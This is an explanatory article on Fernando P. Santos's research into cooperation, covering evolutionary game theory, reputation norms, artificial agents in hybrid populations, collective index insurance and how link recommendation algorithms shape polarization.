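# Fernando P. Santos on cooperation, evolutionary game theory and cooperative AI

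## Who is Fernando P. Santos, and how does he model cooperation?

Fernando P. Santos is a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam who studies how cooperation arises and breaks down in groups of people, software agents or both. Most of his work concerns social dilemmas, situations in which each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all would be better off if all cooperated. Overfishing and climate agreements are examples. His main tool is evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread in a population whose members copy the more successful ones more often. Biologists used it first, and Santos and his co-authors apply it to social norms, farm insurance, robots and social media.

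### Career

Fernando P. Santos received his doctorate in 2018 from Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, where Francisco C. Santos, Jorge M. Pacheco and Ana Paiva supervised him. His thesis on reputation won the Victor Lesser award for dissertations on multi-agent systems. He often publishes with Francisco C. Santos, and in 2018 the two published a *Nature* paper on reputation with Pacheco. Fernando Santos then worked at Princeton with the ecologist Simon A. Levin before moving to Amsterdam, where he is now an associate professor and leads the Prosocial Dynamics Lab.

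Two grants fund his current research. In 2023 the European Research Council gave him a Starting Grant, a personal award of about 1.5 million euros over five years, according to the University of Amsterdam's *ERC Starting Grant for eight UvA and Amsterdam UMC researchers* (2023). It funds RE-LINK, a project on link recommendation algorithms, which suggest whom a social network's users should connect with or follow. In March 2024 the Dutch research council NWO funded a project on reputation in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn at once by trial and error, each from the rewards it receives. According to the University of Amsterdam (2024), the project's premise is that artificial agents will probably face the same dilemmas of cooperation that humans evolved to solve.

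### The method, step by step

Santos (2023), in *Dynamics of Cooperation and Conflict in Multiagent Systems*, described his aim as working out how the rules and incentives of single encounters produce long-run patterns in a whole population. The donation game is the simplest place to see how he does it. A donor may pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Let two players each decide whether to donate to the other, with b = 2 and c = 1. The first player's payoffs are then:

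| | Other player donates | Other player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Donate | 1 | −1 |
| Refuse | 2 | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, a player who refuses to cooperate (defects) gets exactly 1 more by avoiding the cost of cooperating. Defection is therefore the dominant strategy, even though two players who defect get 0 each and would get 1 each if they both cooperated.

Now put the game into a large population whose members meet at random. If a share x of them cooperate, a cooperator earns 2x − 1 on average and a defector earns 2x, so the gap is 1 at every value of x. From time to time one member compares its payoff with that of another, picked at random, and may copy the other's strategy. The probability of copying is

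P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·ΔF))

Here ΔF is how much more the other member earns, and β sets how strongly payoffs influence the choice. If β = 1 and a cooperator compares itself with a defector, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. A defector comparing itself with a cooperator has a gap of −1 and still copies with probability 0.27. The rule is designed to allow such mistakes. With β = 0, the probability of copying is always 0.5. *Strategic competition in informal risk sharing mechanism versus collective index insurance* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses β = 10 in a model of farm insurance, and at that value a gap of 1 makes copying almost certain.

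If half the population cooperates, about 25 out of 100 comparisons have a cooperator looking at a defector, and 18 of those cooperators switch. In another 25, a defector looks at a cooperator, and 7 of those defectors switch. The net loss is about 11 cooperators, and the number keeps falling until hardly anyone donates.

If members only imitate each other, then once everybody happens to use the same strategy, there is nothing else to copy and the population stays there for good. So the modeller adds mutation, meaning that a member picks a strategy at random with a small probability μ, and the population never settles permanently. With 100 members and two strategies, it has 101 possible states, from no cooperators to 100, and the modeller can write down the probability of moving from each state to the next. Those probabilities determine the share of time the population spends in each state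 over the long run, regardless of where it started. In the bare donation game, it spends almost all of that time near zero cooperators. In much of his work, Santos adds something to a game like this one, such as reputations or a choice of partner, and checks whether the long-run distribution changes.

A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a population ends in a given stable state. The donation game has only one basin, since every mixed population moves towards defection, but group problems often have more than one.

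### Thresholds, and agents that never change

In a collective-risk dilemma, everyone in a group risks a loss unless enough members contribute. Climate negotiations are the standard illustration, since emissions cuts by a few countries achieve little, but everyone is spared if enough countries make them. A small example can show the form of the payoffs in *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game*. Suppose groups of three are drawn at random and each member starts with 10. A contributor gives up 3 whether or not the group succeeds. If at least two members contribute, nobody loses anything more. If fewer do, each member loses the 10 with probability 0.8. In a successful group, a contributor ends with 7 and a free rider with 10. In a failed group, a contributor ends with −1 on average and a free rider with 2.

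A contribution makes a difference only when exactly one of the other two members contributes. It then raises the contributor's expected holding by 8, so contributing is worthwhile if 8 times the chance of making a difference exceeds the cost of 3. If a share x of the population contributes, that chance is 2x(1 − x), and the expected gain equals the cost at x = 25% and x = 75%. Below 25%, a contribution is usually wasted, and contributors die out. Between the two values, contributors earn more than free riders and spread. Above 75%, most groups succeed anyway, so free riding spreads. The population therefore has two stable outcomes. It ends with nobody contributing if it starts below 25%, and with three quarters contributing if it starts above 25%. Members average 2 in the first outcome and 6.5 in the second.

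A designer can try to push a population over a line like this. Paiva, Santos and Santos (2018), in *Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents*, proposed that a minority of carefully built agents could tip a society of humans and machines towards helping behaviour. Such a society is a hybrid population, in which people, or adaptive agents standing for them, interact with artificial agents. The simplest addition is a fixed-strategy agent, whose designer sets its behaviour permanently. Suppose 20 people out of 100 contribute in the example, which is too few. Adding seven agents that always contribute brings the share to 27 out of 107, just over the line, and imitation then raises it further. The designer could later withdraw the agents and the people would stay in the better basin.

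The same approach fails in the donation game, because defection still yields 1 more than cooperation no matter how many fixed cooperators there are. The calculation also assumes that people copy a machine as readily as they copy a neighbour. Paiva and colleagues treated people's response to machines as an open question, and they expected that agents built to do good would compete with others built to serve the interests of a few, such as bots that spread misinformation.

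### Do people want cooperative partners only after a loss?

In much of the earlier research on free riding, the remedy was to identify defectors and refuse to play with them. That research dealt mostly with games that have no threshold. When a group needs only a certain number of contributors to succeed, a defector may be tolerable. Santos, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2019), in *Outcome-based Partner Selection in Collective Risk Dilemmas*, tested how people handle this, using robots as teammates because a robot plays exactly the strategy the experimenter wants.

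Seventy people aged 22 to 63 each formed an imaginary band with two robots. In each of five rounds, a player put one die either into an instrument, which improved the album, or into marketing, which raised that player's own profit if the album succeeded. One robot always chose the instrument and the other always chose marketing. The experimenters scripted the dice so that half of the participants won and half lost, then asked each participant which robot they would take into a future game. The cooperative robot was chosen by 34 of the 35 participants who had lost and 21 of the 35 who had won.

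A gap this large between the two groups would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). Santos and colleagues also concluded that people prefer the cooperator only after losing, since the winners' split of 21 to 14 does not differ significantly from an even one. That seems too strong, because with only 35 winners, the true share who favour the cooperator could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 74%.

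The same six authors ran a second experiment online, published in 2020, that helps to settle the point. They recruited 90 people on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and kept the 41 who passed checks of attention and understanding. These participants played alongside two software agents, again one of each kind and again with scripted dice. Then they rated from 1 to 7 how much they would like to join various pairs of teammates:

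| Defectors among the two teammates | Average rating after a win | Average rating after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.05 | 6.79 |
| One | 4.05 | 2.26 |
| Two | 1.64 | 1.16 |

Winners and losers differ significantly in the first two rows. But winners also liked the team without defectors best, by two points, so people do look for cooperative partners after a win. Losing mostly makes them less tolerant of a single free rider. The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction, because the authors had to discard more than half of the sample and the teams were hypothetical.

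To explore why such a habit might last, Santos and his coauthors built an evolutionary model in which three kinds of cooperator compete against defectors. Unconditional cooperators play with anyone, so defectors can exploit them. Strict cooperators refuse any group that contains a defector. This protects them, but they rarely get to play. When half of 100 agents defect, a strict cooperator placed in a random group of eight has less than a 1% chance of finding no defectors in it. Outcome-based cooperators refuse defectors only if their previous group failed. While cooperators are rare, they behave strictly and deny defectors the benefits of cooperation. Once enough groups succeed, they accept defectors again and collect the benefit even in groups that include one or two.

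The outcome-based strategy did better than the strict one when the cost of contributing was low, and better than the unconditional one when the cost was high. A high threshold helped it against both, though the strict strategy did slightly better if every member had to contribute. The authors then simulated all eight strategies their set-up allowed, in groups of seven that needed six contributors, with agents who often failed to recognise a defector. Cooperation became established once agents recognised defectors more than about one time in ten, or somewhat more often if the cost of contributing was higher. Outcome-based cooperators ended up nearly as common as unconditional ones. Cooperation disappeared when the authors removed the choice of partner.

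### Insurance that takes a village

Farmers in poor countries face a collective-risk problem. Neighbours can help one family through a bad year, but not when drought hits the whole village. Ordinary insurance needs an expert to assess the damage on each farm, which is hard to arrange and raises the premium. Index insurance avoids this by paying out whenever a weather measure such as rainfall crosses a set level. Its weakness is basis risk, which means that payouts may not match losses. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, out of 100 insured farmers in a season, 17 suffer a disaster and receive a payout, 3 suffer one and receive nothing, 3 receive a payout without a loss, and 77 have neither a loss nor a payout.

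Santos, Pacheco, Francisco C. Santos and Levin studied a possible fix in *Dynamics of informal risk sharing in collective index insurance*, published in *Nature Sustainability* in 2021. The insurer covers a group, and members who receive a payout without a loss put part of this windfall into a pool for members with uncovered losses. With the figures above, there are three windfalls and three uncovered losses, so the two can roughly cancel out. This creates a dilemma, because each farmer does better by keeping a windfall, but if everyone does that, the pool is empty and policyholders again go unpaid in 3 disasters out of 20.

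*Prospects, dynamics and dilemmas of agricultural insurance*, the researchers' own account of the study, names two conditions for lasting uptake. A critical mass of farmers must join at the start, and members must monitor each other so that payouts are shared fairly. The first condition may matter because small groups often have no windfall to share. If windfalls strike farmers independently, a member with an uncovered loss in a group of 10 has only a 24% chance that anyone else received a windfall that season, compared with 95% in a group of 100. Early joiners therefore get a poor deal, much like lone contributors below the 25% line. Pacheco, Francisco C. Santos and Levin had already treated collective insurance as a coordination problem with a threshold in *Evolutionary dynamics collective index insurance*.

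Wang and colleagues, who work independently of Santos, modelled farmers choosing between index insurance, an informal village pool and no cover. When a disaster took 20% of a farmer's wealth, most farmers went without cover. At 50%, most chose the village pool. At 80%, the outcome depended on basis risk, the chance that a disaster triggers no payout. Insurance prevailed if almost every disaster triggered a payout, and the village pool prevailed if only half of them did. When 3 disasters in 20 went unpaid, either could prevail, depending on how many farmers began with each. The two-basin pattern therefore also appears in a separate model with different payoffs.

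These are predictions about simplified farmers, and the 2021 study did not test them in the field. Santos and other co-authors later came closer to doing so in *Prosocial preferences improve climate risk management in subsistence farming communities*, which used data from Nepal and Ethiopia. They found that offering insurance may create a new social dilemma, which is relevant to the worry that such schemes crowd out the help neighbours already give each other.

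### What the models leave out

Agents in these models follow a few simple strategies, are equally likely to meet anyone in the population, and copy whichever strategies are more successful. Real people talk, hold grudges and deal mostly with the same few neighbours. The modeller also has to choose β and μ, often without measuring how the people being modelled imitate or experiment.

Santos and his co-authors accept this because with three strategies they can write out every payoff and every transition, and see exactly why one strategy displaces another. With eight, the equations become unwieldy and they have to simulate. So they start with a small model to find the mechanism, then add strategies to check that it still holds, as it did for outcome-based cooperation. The larger model still assumes random mixing, so it remains unclear how the strategy would fare in a workplace where the same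 five people form every team. RE-LINK drops that assumption. In the project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, behaviour evolves on a network that grows as an algorithm recommends new connections.

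## How do reputations sustain cooperation among people and artificial agents?

In the basic donation game, nobody remembers who helped. Suppose instead that Clara sees Ana help Bruno. Clara later helps Ana because of what she saw, although Ana has never helped Clara. This is indirect reciprocity, in which people who help others later receive help from third parties. Santos summarized it as "I help A and B helps me" in *The simple logic of cooperation*, his account of how the 2018 *Nature* paper came about.

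It is harder to decide what Clara should think if Ana refuses to help Bruno, and Bruno is known for never helping anyone. A social norm is the rule that turns an observed action into a good or bad reputation. Many of Santos's models use norms that depend on two facts, what the donor did and whether the recipient had a good name. That makes four possible situations and 16 possible norms. Researchers have concentrated on four of them, which they write as lists of ones (a good name) and zeros (a bad name):

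| Norm | Help good | Refuse good | Help bad | Refuse bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image score | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Simple standing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shunning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stern-judging | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The norms differ only when the recipient is bad. Under image score, Ana loses her good name if she refuses to help Bruno, even though he is a free rider. Under simple standing she keeps it whatever she does, and under shunning she loses it whatever she does. Under stern-judging she keeps it by refusing him and loses it by helping him. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) named this last norm in *Stern-Judging*; the Santos here is Francisco, not Fernando.

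People in these models mostly choose among three strategies: always help, never help, and help only the good. Suppose a share x of a large population helps only the good, everyone else never helps, the norm is stern-judging, and nobody makes mistakes. Those who help only the good always have a good reputation, while never-helpers have one only if their last partner was bad. If g is the share of people with a good reputation, a person who helps only the good receives bx on average and loses cg. A never-helper receives bx(1 − g) and loses nothing. The difference is g(bx − c), so helping only the good does better once x exceeds c/b, which is 20% if b = 5 and c = 1, and 50% if b = 2 and c = 1. Because of this threshold, the donation game with reputations has two basins of attraction instead of one.

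### Why stern-judging does well in small societies

In a small population, chance can carry people across such a line in either direction. *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2016) calculated how often people would donate in the long run under each norm, with b = 5, c = 1 and occasional errors. Stern-judging produced the most cooperation at every population size examined. Simple standing produced less in small populations but about as much in large ones. Most norms outside the four in the table produced almost no cooperation.

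Simple standing is too lenient because people who always help keep a good name even when they help people who never do. They therefore do as well as choosier people and can become common by chance, and people who never help then exploit them. Shunning is too harsh because anyone who meets a bad person gets a bad name. Bad names pile up, and people stop helping each other even if all of them are willing to help the good. Under image score, the population spends most of its time with nobody helping.

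The model also included a perverse strategy of helping only people with bad reputations. Under stern-judging, the population spent about half its time with everyone following this strategy. Cooperation was still high because "good" and "bad" had swapped meanings, so that everyone had a bad reputation and helped others who had one.

### A search through 65,536 norms

These norms don't take the past into account, but people might want to treat somebody who has always been bad differently from somebody who slipped once. In *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018) therefore added the donor's own reputation and the recipient's previous reputation. A norm now depends on four yes-or-no facts, which combine into 16 situations, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible norms. Donors know three reputations when they decide whether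 to help, which gives eight situations and 2^8, or 256, strategies.

The authors measured a norm's complexity by writing the condition for earning a good reputation as a logical formula, a list of alternatives joined by "or", and counting the terms in the shortest version. For image score, the formula is "the donor helped", which has one term. For simple standing, it is "the donor helped, or the recipient was bad", which has two. For stern-judging, it is "the donor helped and the recipient was good, or the donor refused and the recipient was bad", which has four. The most complex norms have 32.

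They then simulated imitation and mutation in a population of 50 under each norm. Everyone began with a random strategy, and each type of error occurred 1% of the time. Only about 0.2% of the norms, or roughly 130, led to donations in more than 90% of interactions. Stern-judging was the simplest of these, and more complex norms did no better. Simple standing, which works well when people have fewer strategies to choose from, did not produce high cooperation.

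The successful norms share a pattern. Donors become good if they help someone who is good now and was good before, and bad if they refuse such a person. If a good donor meets someone who is bad now and was bad before, the donor stays good by refusing and becomes bad by helping. Simple standing breaks this last rule. The pattern determines the donor's new reputation in only six of the 16 situations, so 1,024 norms fit it. Only about 130 norms passed 90%, so fitting the pattern does not guarantee success.

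Santos and his co-authors also tested a penalty for complex strategies. Each term in a strategy's formula reduced a player's payoff by 0.1, a tenth of what a donor gives up to help. The penalty was therefore 0.1 for helping only people with good reputations, 0.2 for helping only people whose reputations were good both now and before, and zero for always helping or never helping. Stern-judging still produced high cooperation, but norms that used past reputations no longer did.

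In their *Nature* commentary *Simple moral code supports cooperation*, Efferson and Fehr (2018), who had reviewed the paper, called stern-judging an especially powerful system for driving cooperation. They noted that people in this model could use much more information than those in earlier ones. The success of a simple norm is more impressive because more complex norms were available. Santos and colleagues also pointed to experiments in which infants preferred characters who harmed those who had hindered others. This preference fits stern-judging, though it is weak evidence of how adults in a community judge each other. The simulations imposed one norm on everybody, so they do not show that a population would adopt stern-judging on its own.

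### Four agents in a population of 100

Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, tested whether artificial agents with fixed strategies could increase cooperation among people. They modelled a population of 100, made up of people and agents, in which everybody's reputation is public. When the recipient of help gains twice what the helper gives up (b = 2, c = 1), helping only those with good reputations is advantageous only if half the population does it, and cooperation normally fails under all four social norms they studied. When four of the 100 were agents that helped only those with good reputations, cooperation rose considerably under image score, simple standing and stern-judging.

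Four agents, far fewer than half the population, have such an effect partly because people can copy them but they never copy people. In the simplified calculation above, with β = 1, a never-helper who compares itself with one of the four copies it about 38% of the time, even though never-helpers earn more. Each person who copies an agent makes a good reputation slightly more valuable. Pires and Santos also ran a version in which people could not copy the agents. The effect was weaker but followed the same pattern, so the agents also influence people by helping those with a good reputation and refusing to help the rest. When the benefit was only 1.1 times the cost, about 15% of the population had to be agents, compared with about 5% before, to bring nearly everyone to cooperate under simple standing and stern-judging.

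Agents that always help had little effect on people's behaviour. They help those who never help as readily as anyone else, so a bad reputation has no consequences in dealings with them. But even a small number of agents that never help destroyed cooperation under every norm, including when the benefit of a donation was high.

People may also be biased about machines. When everyone always regarded the agents as good, agents that helped only those with good reputations raised cooperation under all four norms, including shunning. When everyone always regarded them as bad, a few agents still raised cooperation, but larger numbers reduced it because the agents refused to help each other and lowered reputations generally.

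Pires and Santos warned against reading this as a case for trusting AI uncritically and called for experiments with people. They also raised the ethical problem of letting autonomous systems decide which behaviour is acceptable.

### When people disagree about who is good

The main objection to all these results is that they assume people agree about each other's reputations. In the models, one observer judges each donor, the verdict spreads by gossip, and everybody accepts it, apart from occasional errors. Real people see different things and form their own opinions.

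Suppose Clara wrongly believes that Bruno is bad and refuses to help him. Ana thinks well of Bruno, so she sees the refusal as unjustified and decides that Clara is bad. Later Ana refuses to help Clara, and somebody who likes Clara thinks worse of Ana. This is the punishment dilemma, in which people who disagree about who deserves help cannot tell justified punishment from selfishness and end up punishing people for punishing others.

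Stern-judging is especially vulnerable to disagreement because its verdict on a donor reverses when the recipient is bad instead of good. If Ana and Clara disagree about Bruno, they will also disagree about anyone who helps him or refuses to. Errors keep adding disagreements and nothing removes them, so eventually two people agree about a third only half the time, as they would by chance. Under simple standing, both observers approve of a donor who helps, which ends some disagreements.

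Eight months after the *Nature* paper, *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) examined the "leading eight", norms known to sustain cooperation when reputations are public. They include stern-judging and simple standing. When information was private and unreliable, most of the eight failed to evolve, and the rest could not sustain full cooperation.

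In *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) let people's norms evolve along with their behaviour. They used a supercomputer to compare 2,080 combinations of a norm and a rule for acting. Cooperation was hard to maintain in populations where anyone could meet anyone. Even when stern-judging competed only against always helping and never helping, its followers did not cooperate reliably with each other or become common. Cooperation evolved reliably in populations divided into groups. The most successful norm there resembles image score, except that a good person may refuse to help a bad one without losing their good reputation.

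This is a serious problem for the claim that stern-judging is the best norm, which seems to hold only if people largely agree about reputations. It is less of a problem for the broader idea that a simple norm can be enough, since Murase and Hilbe's winning norm is also simple. Their approach also avoids a weakness that *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* identifies in standard models, which assume that everyone uses the same norm even though experiments show that people's norms vary.

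One possible remedy is for people to judge a donor from the donor's own point of view. Ana might realise that Clara believed Bruno was bad, and forgive her. In *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, Radzvilavicius et al. found that such empathy supports more cooperation when opinions differ, and that it can spread and persist.

### One agent that everybody meets

In *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires and Santos (2025) tried another remedy. In their model, 100 people hold private opinions of each other and have a certain share of their interactions with an artificial agent that helps only those it considers good. The agent could be a single central system or many copies that never disagree because they share their records. People cannot imitate it. They judge each other by the social norm, but they judge the agent by its actions alone, as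 under image score. Pires and Santos based this difference on research suggesting that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by what they do.

Without the agent, cooperation stayed close to zero under simple standing, shunning and stern-judging, even when the benefit was much larger than the cost. Under image score it remained below 65%. A small share of interactions with the agent was enough to raise cooperation under image score and simple standing. Stern-judging and shunning required a larger share, after which cooperation jumped and became almost universal.

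A rough calculation suggests how much more. If people's opinions of each other don't predict behaviour, someone who always helps can benefit from helping only through the agent. With b = 3 and c = 1, a helper gains at most 3 more than a never-helper from each interaction with the agent but loses 1 in every interaction, so helping can be worthwhile only if the agent accounts for more than a third of all interactions. Pires and Santos concluded that limited contact is enough, which fits image score and simple standing better than stern-judging.

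The agent deals directly with many people, so it can tell who helps and refuse to help those who don't. As contact with it increased, people's own opinions also came to separate helpers from never-helpers. Under simple standing with b = 3 and c = 1, the population went from never helping to a majority who always help and a minority who help only people with good reputations. Most people no longer needed to discriminate because the agent did it for them. An agent that always helped reduced cooperation under image score and simple standing.

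Cooperation came with less disagreement under simple standing and stern-judging, but with more under shunning, where people had previously agreed that nearly everyone was bad.

The study only partly resolves the objection. It treats people's opinions as private, but the remedy depends on a single, perfectly consistent judge that everyone meets, and people still share one norm for judging each other. Like the 2024 model, it involved no human subjects.

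### Children, a robot and LEGO bricks

In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, Santos and three colleagues (Neto, Pires et al., 2025) recruited 131 children aged 8 to 10 at a school in Western Europe to play a game with a small robot. Each player started with three LEGO bricks and chose whether to play or keep them. If both played, each ended with five. If only one played, that player lost all three and the other kept three. The children put their bricks into a shared tower.

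Each child first watched the robot play with another child, whom the researchers had told to cooperate. The robot cooperated in front of half of the children and kept its bricks in front of the other half. Then the watching child played with the robot, which now always cooperated. A researcher outside the room controlled it. The researchers excluded 15 children who had refused to cooperate when it was their turn to help with a demonstration, leaving 58 in each condition. Of the children who had seen the robot cooperate, 81% played their bricks, compared with 36% of those who had seen it refuse (p < 0.001).

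Children use what they have seen a robot do to somebody else, and the effect is large. It is less clear whether they were rewarding the robot for being kind. This game is a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best choice if the other player also cooperates. A child who wants as many bricks as possible should cooperate if the chance that the robot will cooperate is above 60%, since 0.6 × 5 = 3. Children who had seen it refuse may simply have expected it to refuse again. In a donation game, a donor who helps gives something up whatever the other player does, so a similar result there would be stronger evidence of indirect reciprocity. Neto and colleagues noted that trust plays a role in the stag hunt and proposed studying it separately.

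The experiment also cannot show which norm the children used. They only saw the robot cooperate or refuse to cooperate with a cooperative child, and all four norms lead to the same judgments in those cases. Distinguishing the norms would require children to watch the robot deal with somebody who had behaved badly.

A simulation then used the two percentages to model a robot that learns by trial and error over 2,000 rounds. In each round, the robot meets a new child who has watched the previous round. Always cooperating would earn the robot 0.81 × 5, or about 4 bricks a round, compared with 3 for refusing. But a robot that has just refused and then tries cooperating earns only 0.36 × 5, or 1.8 on average, so cooperating at first appears worse than refusing. Two standard learning algorithms, epsilon-greedy and UCB1, still cooperated in about 95% and 93% of rounds, while a third, Thompson sampling,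 cooperated in about 60%. Part of that gap may arise because the first two had been tuned to cooperate as much as possible in this scenario and the third had not.

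## Do recommendation algorithms polarize people or treat them unfairly?

In most of the models so far, people meet at random. On a social network, an algorithm influences who meets whom through suggestions such as "People you may know". Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, studied how these suggestions affect political opinions in the long run. Opinions in their model split into opposed camps even though it left out people's tendency to connect with those who agree with them, which several earlier models had used to explain polarization.

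### Five people and their shared contacts

Their algorithm favours people who are structurally similar to the user, meaning they share many of the user's contacts. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* that Meta, X and LinkedIn all tell users that shared connections and common interests help determine which people the platforms suggest. Santos also co-wrote this paper, which extends the 2021 rule for shared contacts and is the source of the parameter values below.

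Say Ana is connected to Bruno and Clara, and the algorithm can suggest David or Eva. David is connected to both Bruno and Clara, so he and Ana share two contacts. Eva is connected only to Clara, so she and Ana share one. The chance of each suggestion is proportional to the number of shared contacts raised to a power η, which sets how much shared contacts matter:

| η | Chance of David | Chance of Eva |
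|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% |

The full rule adds a little noise, so that the algorithm occasionally suggests someone with no shared contacts.

Ana always accepts the suggestion and then drops one of her old contacts at random, because people have limited attention. If the algorithm suggests David, then Ana, David and whichever contact she keeps, Bruno or Clara, are all connected to each other. Everybody on the network takes a turn, and over many rounds these triangles form tight-knit groups with few links to the outside.

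An opinion in this model is a number. Zero is neutral, and positive and negative numbers stand for opposite sides. After each round of new links, everyone's opinion changes at once:

new opinion = 0.99 × old opinion + 0.1 × average pull of contacts

A contact with opinion x pulls with strength tanh(0.3x), which levels off at 1 and −1, so a contact at 10 pulls only a tenth harder than one at 5. Without any pull, people slowly lose interest and their opinions drift back to zero. Someone whose contacts are all near 10 also ends up near 10, so moderation depends on having contacts on both sides. If three quarters of the contacts are near 10 and the rest near −10, the person settles at about 5, and with an even split, at zero.

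When the algorithm suggests people at random, the whole network ends up on the same side. When it strongly favours people who share contacts, groups can separate before that happens. A group that happens to lean positive drifts towards 10 while another drifts towards −10. These groups are echo chambers, although nobody chose a contact for their opinions. In a summary for the University of Amsterdam, the authors concluded that even small changes to how an algorithm makes suggestions could significantly affect polarization.

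One obvious change is to suggest people who share few contacts with the user. This could backfire, because some people respond to opponents by moving further away from their views. Santos, Lelkes and Levin therefore simulated networks containing both people who move towards their opponents and people who move away. Connecting people with few shared contacts moderated opinions in these networks. How well this would work on a real platform presumably depends on how many users move away from their opponents, which a simulation cannot measure.

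### When the algorithm also looks for agreement

Real algorithms use common interests as well as shared contacts, so Dantas Franco and colleagues combined the two. A weight ρ sets how much agreement counts, from ρ = 0, where the algorithm considers only shared contacts, to ρ = 1, where it considers only how close two people's opinions are. An exponent β works the same way for agreement as η does for shared contacts.

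Suppose Ana's opinion is 2, Eva's is 3 and David's is 6. David's opinion is four times as far from Ana's as Eva's is, so with β = 1 agreement alone would give Eva an 80% chance and David 20%. Shared contacts alone gave David 67%. With ρ = 0.5, the algorithm averages David's 20% and 67%, which gives him a 43% chance.

The authors measured polarization as the standard deviation of opinions and radicalization as their average distance from zero. The two can differ a lot, as three imaginary populations of 100 show:

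| Opinions | Polarization | Radicalization |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 at 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 90 at 10, 10 at −10 | 6 | 10 |
| 50 at 10, 50 at −10 | 10 | 10 |

The first row is close to what this model produces under random suggestions. Consensus here means everybody holds the same extreme view, so low polarization is not necessarily good.

The results come from 50 simulations of each setting, with β and η equal. Polarization appeared at every value of ρ once similarity counted strongly enough. When agreement had most of the weight, polarization appeared with powers near 1, and the network usually split into two unconnected groups of similar size. When shared contacts had most of the weight, polarization required powers above 1. The network then broke into one large majority and many small opposing communities, which is partly why polarization was lower. The pattern was similar with 300 users.

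Dantas Franco and colleagues then looked for ways to reduce extremism when the algorithm strongly favours agreement. Radicalization was lowest when agreement carried between half and three quarters of the weight and η was below 1, ideally below 0.4. Two camps still formed, but they stayed connected and their opinions were milder. They concluded that a weak dependence on shared contacts can hold a network together.

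This is compatible with the 2021 finding that shared contacts cause polarization, because suggestions based on shared contacts do worse than random ones but can do better than those based on agreement. At η = 0.3, David's two shared contacts give him only a 55% chance against Eva's 45%, so much of the benefit may come from suggestions being nearly random. The paper's supplement supports this reading. When agreement had more than about 65% of the weight, radicalization was lowest at negative values of η, which favour people with fewer shared contacts.

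The authors justify basing suggestions on shared contacts by arguing that people would ignore random ones. This is plausible, but the model can't be used to test it because its users accept every suggestion.

### Do experiments on real platforms agree?

The best-known experiments changed which posts people saw but not their contacts. Researchers working with Meta altered Facebook and Instagram users' feeds during the 2020 US election and published the results in 2023. Grossmann reports in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* that people's political attitudes did not change when they saw less from like-minded sources, fewer reshared posts, or posts in reverse chronological order. Removing reshared posts did reduce political knowledge, according to a *Science* report quoted by Reason (2023).

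Later experiments have given mixed results. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) manipulated YouTube's video suggestions in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people and found limited effects on polarization (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). By contrast, The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment in which researchers changed the feeds of 1,256 US users of X and found that post ranking directly affected political hostility. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a study that found that sorting posts differently can increase consensus and factual understanding.

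All of these experiments concern the ranking or selection of content, so they don't directly test link recommendation. They do test the model's assumption that people's opinions follow what they see. The Meta results suggest that opinions respond less readily than they would under the averaging rule, at least over one election campaign. But the effect in the model builds up over many rounds as everybody's contacts change, so an experiment that alters some people's feeds for a limited time could easily miss it.

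The evidence here on link recommendation comes from simulations. In *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026), people connect either with anyone who shares their opinion or only with friends of friends. Restricting them to friends of friends broke the network into many small pieces, much as favouring shared contacts did for Dantas Franco and colleagues. It also increased polarization, whereas Dantas Franco and colleagues found more polarization when agreement dominated. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) compared content-based and link-based recommendations. Only the content-based ones separated people into groups before their opinions diverged.

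A more serious challenge comes from *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (Cinus, Minici and colleagues, 2022), which found that algorithms that suggest whom to connect with significantly increase echo chambers only if connected people already resemble each other considerably. If echo chambers already exist, the algorithms make almost no difference. These findings held under two very different models of opinion change. In the simulations by Dantas Franco and colleagues, opinions start out random and still polarize, so the results conflict on whether an algorithm can divide an initially mixed population.

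Useful suggestions don't always increase conflict either. *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations* compared 13 algorithms on real networks, using a model of how opinions change, and found that some of the more accurate ones reduced conflict more. But on Larooij and Törnberg's (2025) simulated platform, follower networks formed partisan echo chambers, and six interventions, including chronological feeds, brought only modest improvements or made things worse.

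Real data can't easily show whether recommendation algorithms polarize people. Friends may agree because they influenced each other, because they sought out people like themselves, or because a mutual friend introduced them. Dantas Franco and colleagues noted that all three lead to dense groups of like-minded people. An experiment that changed whom a platform suggests could separate these causes, especially if it changed the suggestions for whole communities.

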